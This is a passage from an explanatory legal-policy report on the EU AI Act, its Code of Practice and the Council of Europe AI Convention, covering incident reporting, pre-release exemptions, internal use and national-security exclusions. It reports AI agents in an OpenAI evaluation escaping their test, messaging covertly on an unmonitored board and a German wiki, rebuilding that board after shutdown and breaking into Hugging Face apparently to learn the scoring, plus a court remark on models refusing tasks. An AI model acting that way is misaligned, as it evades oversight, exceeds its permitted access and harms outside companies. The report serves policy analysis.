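- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

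Until an incident is resolved, the company reports again at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within sixty days of resolving it. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Samwald and colleagues expect signatories to keep track of relevant information from the start, because evidence about an incident is often scattered and companies may lose or overwrite it before they notice the problem.

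### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others, such as WRITER and Fastweb, probably do not train models above the threshold, so the safety chapter has little effect on them. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

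Meta has not signed any part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It announced its refusal in July 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories either.

Companies that don't sign the Code still owe every duty in Articles 53 and 55 if they supply frontier models in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they have to demonstrate compliance in another way, and that they can sign at any time. A company that refuses the Code therefore gives up a ready-made way of satisfying the AI Office, but it might also avoid particular commitments, such as the five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights. It would then have to report "without undue delay", and the AI Office would have to argue about what that means.

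### Which decisions the rules reach

The table sets the duties of a company that has signed the safety chapter against the six decisions.

| Decision | What the developer must do | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whether to train, and at what scale | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 operations | The size and timing of the run |
| 2. Data, objectives and security | Respect copyright opt-outs, publish a summary of the training content, secure the model and its infrastructure | Which behaviour to reward, whether to remove dangerous texts |
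| 3. Tests and stopping rules | Run state-of-the-art tests for at least four named risks, normally with outside evaluators | Which result is unacceptable |
| 4. Internal use before release | Keep the risk assessment current and run lighter tests at chosen points | Where those points fall and what staff may use the model for |
| 5. Release | Complete a full assessment and send the AI Office a model report | Whether, when and in what form to release, within its own risk limit |
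| 6. Monitoring, reporting and withdrawal | Monitor the model and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines | How to monitor and, unless the Commission intervenes, when to withdraw the model |

The rules constrain the developer most on testing, security and incident reporting, but even there they leave it a lot of discretion. On security, for example, a signatory must name the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside criminals, but they must include a foreign intelligence service only if the company expects one to attack.

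The developer has the most freedom in choosing the size of the training run and the level of risk it accepts. Suppose two companies test whether their models help untrained people make a pathogen. One considers the risk unacceptable if people using the model complete the procedure twice as often as people using a search engine. The other sets the threshold at five times as often. Neither the Act nor the Code establishes which threshold is right, so the second company could release a model that the first would hold back.

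The case for letting companies set the limit is that they know their models best, the tests change every few months, and legislators who wrote a limit into the Act in 2023 would probably have chosen a bad one. The obvious objection is that a company gains a great deal from releasing its model and bears only a small part of the harm if something goes wrong.

The Code limits this freedom in some ways. A company has to justify its tiers, and its framework must be "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office could object if its line were far looser than other companies'. The company must also follow the line it sets, since under the Code it may continue developing, supplying or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It can move the line later, but every update needs a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Before the Code, a developer that abandoned a published safety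 policy faced little more than criticism. Now the AI Office monitors whether signatories follow their frameworks.

It is hard to tell how much this changes what companies do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared an earlier draft with the public documents of leading AI companies and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. Both could be right, because a company may have promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities without testing as thoroughly as the Code requires or having to report the results to anyone. If so, the Code's main effect is probably to make companies carry out and document much of what they had already announced.

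### Is product-safety law the wrong tool?

Product-safety law works best when a laboratory can measure the hazard in the product itself. A tester can measure the force needed to pull off a teddy bear's eye, and engineers can agree on how much force it should withstand. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends on who uses it, for what and on whom, and people disagree about what counts as discrimination. Very large-scale harm raises a different problem. Regulators learn about dangerous toys from scattered injuries and then order recalls, but there might be no such warning before a model helps someone release a pathogen.

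Product-safety law also relies heavily on technical standards. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that standards bodies would in practice write many of its rules despite having little experience with fundamental rights. So far the standards have mostly been late. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, lists delayed standards among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

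The chapter on general-purpose models avoids part of this objection. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and its duties extend beyond testing before the first sale. The Code has companies work through scenarios, make forecasts and learn from near misses, and it applies the precautionary principle where the data are too poor for a complete assessment. These methods were designed for hazards that can't be measured with physical instruments.

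The reply is more convincing for large-scale risks than for rights. A company can at least test whether its model can break into a computer network or help a novice make a nerve agent, and a regulator can read the results. Discrimination and privacy are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. A company has to consider risks to fundamental rights when drawing up its wider list, but it decides whether any of them is systemic. If a bank's software unfairly refuses someone a loan, that person will probably get more help from data-protection law, and from the rules on high-risk systems once they apply, than from the frontier developer's model report. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model have the right to complain to the AI Office about its provider, but the people the model affects do not.

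For large-scale risks, it is hard to judge danger from a test result. A test can show that novices do better with a model's help, but not how likely it is that one of them will kill thousands of people, or how small that likelihood should be. For toys, the law and its standards settle much of the equivalent question before an inspection. An inspector of a frontier model can challenge the company's reasoning but has no official limit to compare it with. The EU could create one without rewriting the Act, because harmonised standards are meant to replace the Code and could set common risk tiers for every provider that relies on them.

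## Does either instrument cover a model before it is released?

Both the Convention and the AI Act exempt research and testing before release, but limits on these exemptions could leave a frontier model covered. Under the AI Act, a developer may have to notify the European Commission before training starts. Lawyers disagree about which other duties apply while the company is testing the model or only its own staff use it. The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems.

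### The Convention's research exemption

Article 3(3) of the Convention exempts research and development on AI systems not yet made available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For example, a company's work on software that ranks job applicants is exempt while it tests the software on invented CVs. The exemption ends if the company lets the software reject real applicants in a trial, even if the software is not yet for sale. Exempt research must still comply with human rights law, domestic law and the professional standards of science.

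The Explanatory Report adds a second limit. Once a developer makes a system available, its design and development must in principle comply with the Convention too, so a government could ask after release how the developer chose its data and tests. That would be too late to prevent theft of the weights during training, and it would never happen for a model that the company used only internally.

Babická and Giacomin, lawyers at a human rights organisation called the International Commission of Jurists, object to this delay. They argue in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that without an early check, a developer can build a technology that violates human rights by default. They also complain that the treaty does not explain how to identify research that could do harm. This second problem is probably worse for frontier models than for hiring software,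 because the danger of testing a model's hacking ability depends mostly on how well the developer has isolated the model, and the developer knows far more about that than a government does.

It is also unclear who must be able to use a system before it counts as available. If thousands of a developer's employees use a model every day, a state could reasonably treat the model as available for use, but it could also decide that the phrase means available to outsiders. Each Party would have to settle this in its implementing law.

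According to the Council of Europe, the exemption leaves in place the Parties' duty to exchange information about risks, including risks that arise in research. But this duty applies between governments, which can pass on only what they know, and the treaty does not require developers to tell them anything.

### Two exemptions in the AI Act

The AI Act exempts some work because of its timing and some because of its purpose. The timing exemption, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts a system into service. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, including the company's own use in the EU.

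Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. This exemption has no time limit. Google DeepMind, for example, worked with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute on a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. If they use it only to study flies, it can stay outside the Act.

A frontier developer would probably find it hard to rely on the scientific exemption. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that the words "specifically" and "sole" limit it to models built and used only for science. A general-purpose model that the developer also intends to sell would not qualify.

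It is harder to say whether the Act covers a model that a company builds only to do AI research and never sells. The Act's preamble contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production in a pilot plant as product-oriented. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, while using a model to speed up the training of the company's next product would not.

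Pistillo admits that the analogy has problems. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific, so size is a poor test of whether a project counts as research. The preamble to the EU's data protection law describes scientific research much more broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Under that description, a developer could present more of its work as science but would still have to show that the model served no other purpose.

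### What starts during training

The exemption for work before release does not fit well with the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins months before any sale, and Article 55 also covers risks from development. Yet according to the preamble, providers' obligations should apply once a model is on the market. The table groups the duties by when they start.

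| Duty | When it starts |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of knowing that it will pass the threshold, possibly before training |
| Write a safety framework (Code signatories) | Within four weeks of that notification |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, with lighter tests along the way (Code signatories) | During development |
| Send the model report to the AI Office (Code signatories) | By the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases |
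| Inform businesses that build on the model and publish the training summary | When the model goes on the market |
| Report serious incidents | After release; lawyers dispute whether the duty also covers incidents before it |

One way to reconcile these provisions is to treat the early duties as preparation for release. A company that intends to sell a model in the EU has to start assessing it during training to have the assessment ready in time. Once the model is on sale, the AI Office can ask what the company did earlier. For example, after a September release, it could question the company about tests it skipped in March.

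This leaves a gap for a company that trains a frontier model without planning to release it in the EU. The Act defines a provider partly by whether it places a model on the market, so it is hard to say which duty such a company would breach if it ran no tests. A company that has signed the Code of Practice has also promised to continue developing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act, so a signatory could argue that its promise goes no further than the Act does.

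On this reading, the developer remains free to decide whether to train a model and at what scale. The AI Office can examine the developer's choices of data, security and tests, but mostly after they have been made. Whether the law covers internal use before release depends on a separate argument.

### When only the staff use the model

Developers routinely use their models before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release in 2023, and Anthropic said it used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 substantially before release. Pistillo also cites an estimate from METR, which evaluates AI models, that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

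The AI Act does not mention this practice by name, although a Californian law on frontier developers does. The closest passage is in the preamble, which creates no duties itself but helps courts interpret the articles. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

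A model that corrects the spelling in internal memos would meet both conditions. One that ranks employees for promotion would fail the second, and one that keeps a customer service running would probably fail the first. A model that writes much of the code for the company's next commercial model is a less clear case, because human programmers could have written that code, but perhaps not in time for the release.

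The next sentence of Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. Taken literally, this removes the internal-use exception for frontier models. But one could argue that few obligations are "relevant" until a model is on the market.

Pistillo offers a more careful argument for covering internal use:

1. A model on its own can do little, so a company that wants it to do useful work connects it to tools, data and an interface. The combination is an AI system.
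2. If the company supplies that system to its own staff in the EU, it puts the system into service.
3. Under Recital 97, a model that a provider builds into its own system counts as placed on the market once the system is in service.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even though no customer has seen the model.

The third step relies on the preamble to extend the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market", and a court might reject that reading. Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that put systems into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Pistillo finds the argument persuasive but accepts that the question is open.

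The argument also depends on location. It holds if a developer gives an internal coding agent to engineers in Dublin. If only its staff in California can use the agent, the Act might still apply when colleagues in Dublin use its output. But a company could avoid the question by keeping the agent and its output away from its European offices.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking ability when agents escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated with access to OpenAI's records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message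 board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

Two OpenAI employees gave the company's account at a security conference on 5 August. According to Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, they said OpenAI's monitoring had missed the message board. Staff found it about two months later, after an unrelated outage, and shut it down. A model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the access to Hugging Face followed.

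The AI Act's treatment of the incident depends partly on which model was responsible. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models took part, including its flagship, Sol (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But it also said that an internal research model it had never released was chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

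Küsters, who works at the German think tank cep, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, disagree, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Sol's involvement supports their conclusion, because testing a model already on sale is not testing "prior to" release. The case for a duty to report would have been much weaker if every agent had run on the unreleased model.

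Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which is another possible way around the exemption, but this case does not seem to qualify. The Act uses that phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation to collect data. Although the agents attacked a real company, OpenAI had intended them to stay inside.

A reportable incident must also be serious. The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers the same harms as the Code's deadlines, such as deaths and serious damage to property, but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A break-in at a platform for AI models does not clearly count as serious unless it caused large losses or exposed personal data. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, covers a break-in more clearly because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but it does not make clear whether the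 deadline applies to an unreleased model.

The Convention would have helped Europeans even less. It was not in force, and the United States had only signed it. If it had been in force with the United States as a Party, the American government would have had to decide whether a hacking test could interfere with anyone's rights. It could reasonably have decided in advance that the test could, because such a test can expose other people's data if the isolation fails, or it could have trusted the isolation and treated the test as exempt. Either way, OpenAI would have reported only to whatever authority American law named, and the government would then have shared what it learned with other Parties.

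### What European officials did

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI had informed them of its incident before disclosing it publicly. They said the same of Anthropic, which had just disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies would send more information and that the officials might follow up formally. One official said the incidents showed how important it was for developers to monitor their models.

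Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, gave a different account. He said that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post and that the AI Office should use its powers more actively. The Chinese business reporter 高 (2026) relayed his criticism in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Both accounts could be true if the officials had only short notice and members of parliament had none. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, a few days after the disclosures.

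The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the office had asked companies, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

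OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The AI Office had found that the documents they supplied voluntarily were insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts the testing outside the AI Office's authority. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

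The AI Office can make some progress without settling that dispute. Both companies sell frontier models in the EU and have to secure them, so the Office can ask how they isolate those models during tests. The exemption would matter much more if the Commission tried to penalise OpenAI for what the unreleased model did.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, passing messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed it in September and filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The Next Web points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. Yet a regulator may want to be warned when agents communicate unobserved, especially since a similar message board preceded the attack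 on Hugging Face.

### Should the law cover internal use?

The simplest argument for regulating internal use is that harm can occur before release. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test and had no way to refuse the risk. A law that applies only once a product is sold makes sense for toys, which rarely harm outsiders before then, but agents with access to computers can affect outsiders during development.

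The second argument for covering models before release is that developers use them in AI research, to write code and to help train the next generation. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. If models do more of this work with less supervision, capabilities could grow faster than the company can test them, and a flaw in one model could pass into its successors. A regulator that began looking at a model only once it was released would miss the period when the company made the important decisions.

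Pistillo also argues from consistency. The Act probably covers an internal system built on a narrow model, such as software that sorts CVs for the company's own vacancies, so it would be odd to exempt one only because its model is more general and more capable, when the Act treats those models as the greater danger.

However, regulating models before release could be a heavy burden. Developers make many experimental versions of a model, and fully assessing each one would slow their work. It could also slow safety research, in which staff sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave. The regulator would struggle too, as Stan reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people in July 2026. These are good reasons to keep the duties few but weaker reasons to have none, because the 10^25 threshold already excludes most models, the guidelines treat later versions as the same model,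 and much safety research could fall under the scientific exemption.

Another objection is secrecy. A report on an internal model could reveal a company's research plans months before competitors would otherwise learn of them, and a leak could also help thieves. But signatories to the Code already send the AI Office unredacted safety frameworks, and a brief notice that agents had escaped would reveal much less than a full account of how the company trains its models. Without such a notice, outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose. Küsters credits OpenAI and Hugging Face for what they published, but calls this willingness to publish a weak foundation for a security regime.

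The legal basis is probably the EU's hardest problem in regulating unreleased models. It adopted the AI Act mainly under its power to harmonise national laws for the internal market. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive against tobacco advertising that relied on this power, because much of the ban did nothing to help trade between member states. A model that only employees in California use has little connection with the European market. The EU has a better case for regulating internal use in European offices, or incidents that harm companies in the EU. A state that joined the Convention would not have this difficulty with a developer on its own territory, but it would have to want to regulate the developer's research.

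Küsters makes a narrower proposal, that the Commission clarify how companies should report serious incidents from testing before release. Küsters suggests doing this through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism. Aviation offers a precedent, since independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. But if Article 2(8) excludes testing before release, guidance cannot create a duty to report, and a new commitment in the Code would bind only the companies that agreed to it. To require reports from every developer, the EU would have to amend the Act.

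## What can states leave out through national-security exclusions and reservations?

Both the Convention and the AI Act leave military and intelligence uses of AI largely to national governments. These exclusions last as long as a model is used for defence or national security, whereas the research exemptions lose most of their effect once a developer releases its model. If a company sells a frontier model to both the public and an army, most of the AI Act's duties still apply, because they cover the underlying model that both use. A state that joins the Convention can also reduce its duties by making a reservation, but the treaty allows only one kind.

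### Where the exclusions begin and end

Under Article 3(2) of the Convention, a Party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This covers companies as well as public bodies, so a Party can exempt both an intelligence agency and a contractor that translates intercepted messages for it. But the clause covers only the Party's own security. If a British company sold a surveillance tool to a distant country's secret police, the UK would struggle to describe the sale as protecting British security.

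Article 3(4) is broader. It excludes matters of national defence from the Convention and, unlike Article 3(2), sets no conditions about international law or democratic institutions. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a company does the work. The legislators explain in the preamble that the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

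The word "exclusively" in the AI Act's exclusion matters for dual-use systems, which have both civilian and security purposes. Suppose an immigration office buys software that checks visa applications for forged documents and for links to terrorism. Under the AI Act, the company selling it must make the whole system comply, although the Act does not regulate the terrorism checks. Under the Convention, the exclusion applies only insofar as an activity protects national security, so the treaty covers the forgery checks but may not cover the terrorism checks. If one model does both in a single pass, the government will find them hard to separate and may be tempted to classify both as national security. Both instruments cover ordinary policing, such as investigating burglaries.

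Each Party decides for itself, at least at first, whether the Convention's exclusion applies. But Article 3(2) leaves less to the state's own judgment than the security exception in the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which covers action that a state "considers necessary". Another Party could therefore argue that an activity had nothing to do with national security.

In the EU, the Court of Justice can settle such arguments. In 2020 it rejected the British government's claim that EU privacy rules did not apply to its security agencies' bulk collection of phone and internet records. The agencies got the records by ordering telecoms companies to hand them over, and the court held that the rules covered the companies. That reasoning would be harder to apply to the AI Act, because Article 2(3) expressly excludes national-security work by private companies too.

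### What human-rights law still requires

The exclusions remove duties under the Convention and the AI Act, but other legal duties still apply. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of those rights. Where the relevant human-rights treaty requires it, they must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

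The European Court of Human Rights applied tests of this kind to British bulk interception in 2021. An intelligence agency had collected large volumes of international communications and searched them for material of interest. The court accepted that a state may run such a programme, but found that Britain had violated the right to private life, partly because a minister rather than an independent body had authorised the interception. A court could apply the same tests to an agency that used a frontier model to read the messages. The final judgment in the British case came about eight years after campaigners brought it.

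The protection varies with the circumstances. Babická and Giacomin note that the court has not been consistent about how much latitude it gives states in security cases. States can also suspend some rights, though never the ban on torture, in a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The law of armed conflict adds its own limits. For example, states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it.

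These rules mostly protect people from what a government does with a model. They do not replace the testing and reporting duties that the exclusions remove.

### One model, two versions

Suppose a company sells a frontier model to the public across the EU. It also fine-tunes a version for one member state's defence ministry, which runs it on classified servers to plan operations. The ministry needs to discuss weapons and targets, so the company has trained this version to refuse fewer requests. Assume that the Convention is in force and the EU is a Party to it.

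The AI Act's duties for the public version do not change. The ministry's version comes from the same training run, so much of the company's documentation, testing and security work also covers it.

The ministry's finished system falls outside the Act because its purpose is exclusively military. It is less clear whether the fine-tuned model inside it does too. Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not models, and the Commission's guidelines treat later versions by the same company as the same model. If the exclusion doesn't cover models, the company would have to include the more permissive version in its risk assessment. But a member state could reply that its responsibility for national security would mean little if the Commission could demand test results for a military model. The state would probably prevail in practice, since the EU treaties let it withhold information when disclosure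 would harm its essential security interests.

The table adds a third case, in which the ministry lends its version to the police.

| Version and use | AI Act | Convention, once in force |
|---|---|---|
| Public version, on general sale | All duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | The Party must address the risks in the way its declaration on private actors describes |
| Ministry's version, used to plan operations | No duties for the system; duties for the shared base model remain | No duties; human-rights law and the law of armed conflict still bind the state |
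| Ministry's version, used by police to investigate burglaries | The system comes back into scope, and the police must ensure that it complies | The Party must apply the treaty to the police's use |

If a government paid for a frontier model that nobody else could buy, there would be no public version for the duties to apply to, so the developer could probably train, test and supply the model without telling the AI Office anything. Few governments could afford this today, but a developer might also keep its strongest model for security customers and sell the public a weaker one.

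### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If the law excludes military uses, the main AI-specific rules that still apply may be the developer's own terms of use. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court after the company refused to drop two of its terms.

Since March 2025, Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows how Claude Gov differs from the commercial version, which has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Its usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.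 Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the models.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, called these concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

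Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the procurement law. The government had first argued that Anthropic might have backdoor access to its models in military systems, but by the time of the ruling neither side disputed that the company had none. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose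 another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on 25 September, when it upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. This concern applies even without remote access, because training alone can lead a model to refuse a task. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public-health agency. But the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, and Lin's order records only positive feedback from government customers, apart from the negotiations over restrictions.

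Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Congress might also intervene. A defence bill under discussion in July would have barred the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to the courtroom report *Dispatch from Anthropic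 v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

The Convention would not have protected Anthropic's terms even if the United States had been a Party, because the government could have relied on both exclusions. The courts were applying procurement law and constitutional rights, and neither had to decide whether the military should use AI in autonomous weapons. Existing law would set the only limits under the Pentagon's offer of "all lawful uses."

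Hegseth's position is partly persuasive. Voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and an army cannot base its plans on a supplier that might change the terms. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. These are reasons for legislatures to set the limits, but they are much less persuasive where legislatures have set none.

### Reservations and the federal clause

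An exclusion in a treaty's text is available to every Party, while a reservation is a statement by one state that excludes or changes a provision's effect on that state. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can make a reservation when it signs or ratifies, unless the treaty prohibits it or the reservation would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Other Parties can accept the reservation or object to it, and a Party that does not object within twelve months normally counts as having accepted it.

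When a state makes a reservation to a treaty, the other parties can usually apply it against that state. If France reserves the right to tax a certain import under a trade treaty, Japan can tax the same import from France, which gives states a reason to be careful about making reservations. This deterrent works poorly for human rights, as the UN Human Rights Committee pointed out in 1994. If one state refuses to give its residents a way to contest automated decisions, another state gains nothing by denying its own residents the same right.

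The AI convention allows only one reservation, for federal states. Under Article 33, a federal state may limit its obligations to those that fit its division of powers between the central government and its constituent states. The treaty must still apply to the central government. If a provision falls to constituent states that have no constitutional duty to legislate, the central government must recommend it to them, but it does not breach the treaty merely because they ignore the recommendation.

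Declarations are easily confused with reservations, and some treaty databases file them as such. Norway's declaration on private actors might therefore look like an opt-out, although it commits Norway to apply the treaty more fully. The Vienna Convention classifies a statement by its effect, whatever its name, so a "declaration" that cancelled one of the treaty's duties would be a prohibited reservation. A state can also specify which of its territories the treaty covers. The Council of Europe considers it incompatible with the treaty's purpose to leave out part of a country without a valid reason, such as a separate legal system. This should make it difficult for a government to exempt a region because it has large data centres.

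The United States would be the most important country to use the federal clause. If it ratified with this reservation, the treaty would bind federal agencies in their civilian work. But Congress cannot order state legislatures to pass laws, so Texas could keep using software to decide welfare claims without the treaty's safeguards. The federal government would only have to encourage Texas to adopt them.

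The clause should matter less for frontier developers. They sell across state lines, and Congress can regulate such trade, so the federal government could hardly argue that the Constitution leaves regulating frontier models to states such as California. It would not need this argument anyway, because the Convention already lets it rely on voluntary measures for private companies.

The drafters cite a similar clause in the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, and the United States used that clause when it joined. Under the cybercrime treaty, a federal state may not use the reservation to exclude or substantially diminish its main duties, but the AI convention has no equivalent safeguard. The Senate could also attach its own interpretations to the AI convention and declare that American courts may not apply it without a further statute, as it did when it approved the International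 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992.

### Would states have joined without the exclusions?

Babická and Giacomin argue that the Convention leaves out two of the fields in which AI matters most. They are particularly worried about autonomous weapons and warn that governments already invoke national security to avoid their human-rights obligations on AI. Frontier models have other dangerous uses, such as attacking another country's networks or searching the private messages of a whole population. Military technology also tends to be put to civilian use later, after its designers have made the main choices without any of the treaty's safeguards.

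The usual justification for these exclusions is that states would not have accepted a treaty that covered their armies and intelligence agencies. This is convincing for defence, because the Council of Europe's Statute was an obstacle to covering it, and a government that will not let its allies inspect a weapon is unlikely to accept an AI treaty that covers one. Babická and Giacomin object that the Statute also gives the organisation authority over human rights, which apply in wartime too. That authority would support rules on how a military system treats people, but probably not on how a defence ministry builds or tests it.

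The reply is weaker for national security. When European governments modernised the Council of Europe's data-protection convention in 2018, they agreed to cover security agencies and to allow exceptions only where the law provides for them and they are necessary and proportionate. They could have done the same for AI. Babická and Giacomin report that the European Commission lobbied for exclusions that matched the AI Act, so the pressure did not come only from the United States and other countries outside the EU. The negotiating records are secret, so nobody outside the talks can tell which governments would have walked away. The broad exclusions may have helped to win signatures, but so far only the EU has ratified the treaty.

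The negotiators could also have included national security in the treaty and let states make reservations about it. Each state making a reservation would then have had to state publicly what it was leaving out, and the others could have objected. Or the treaty could have required every Party to assess the risks of its security agencies' AI and appoint an independent body to check the results, without sharing them with other governments. Either approach would have protected military secrets while giving someone outside the agency a reason to ask how a model like Claude Gov behaves when its developer can no longer monitor it.

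## What happens when a state or a developer does not comply?

A government that breaks the Convention has to answer questions from the other Parties, but nobody can fine it, and it can leave on three months' notice. A developer that breaks the AI Act risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and, at worst, an order to take its model off the European market. The European Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned many developers but had not yet opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic over that summer's break-ins.

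### Pressure on governments

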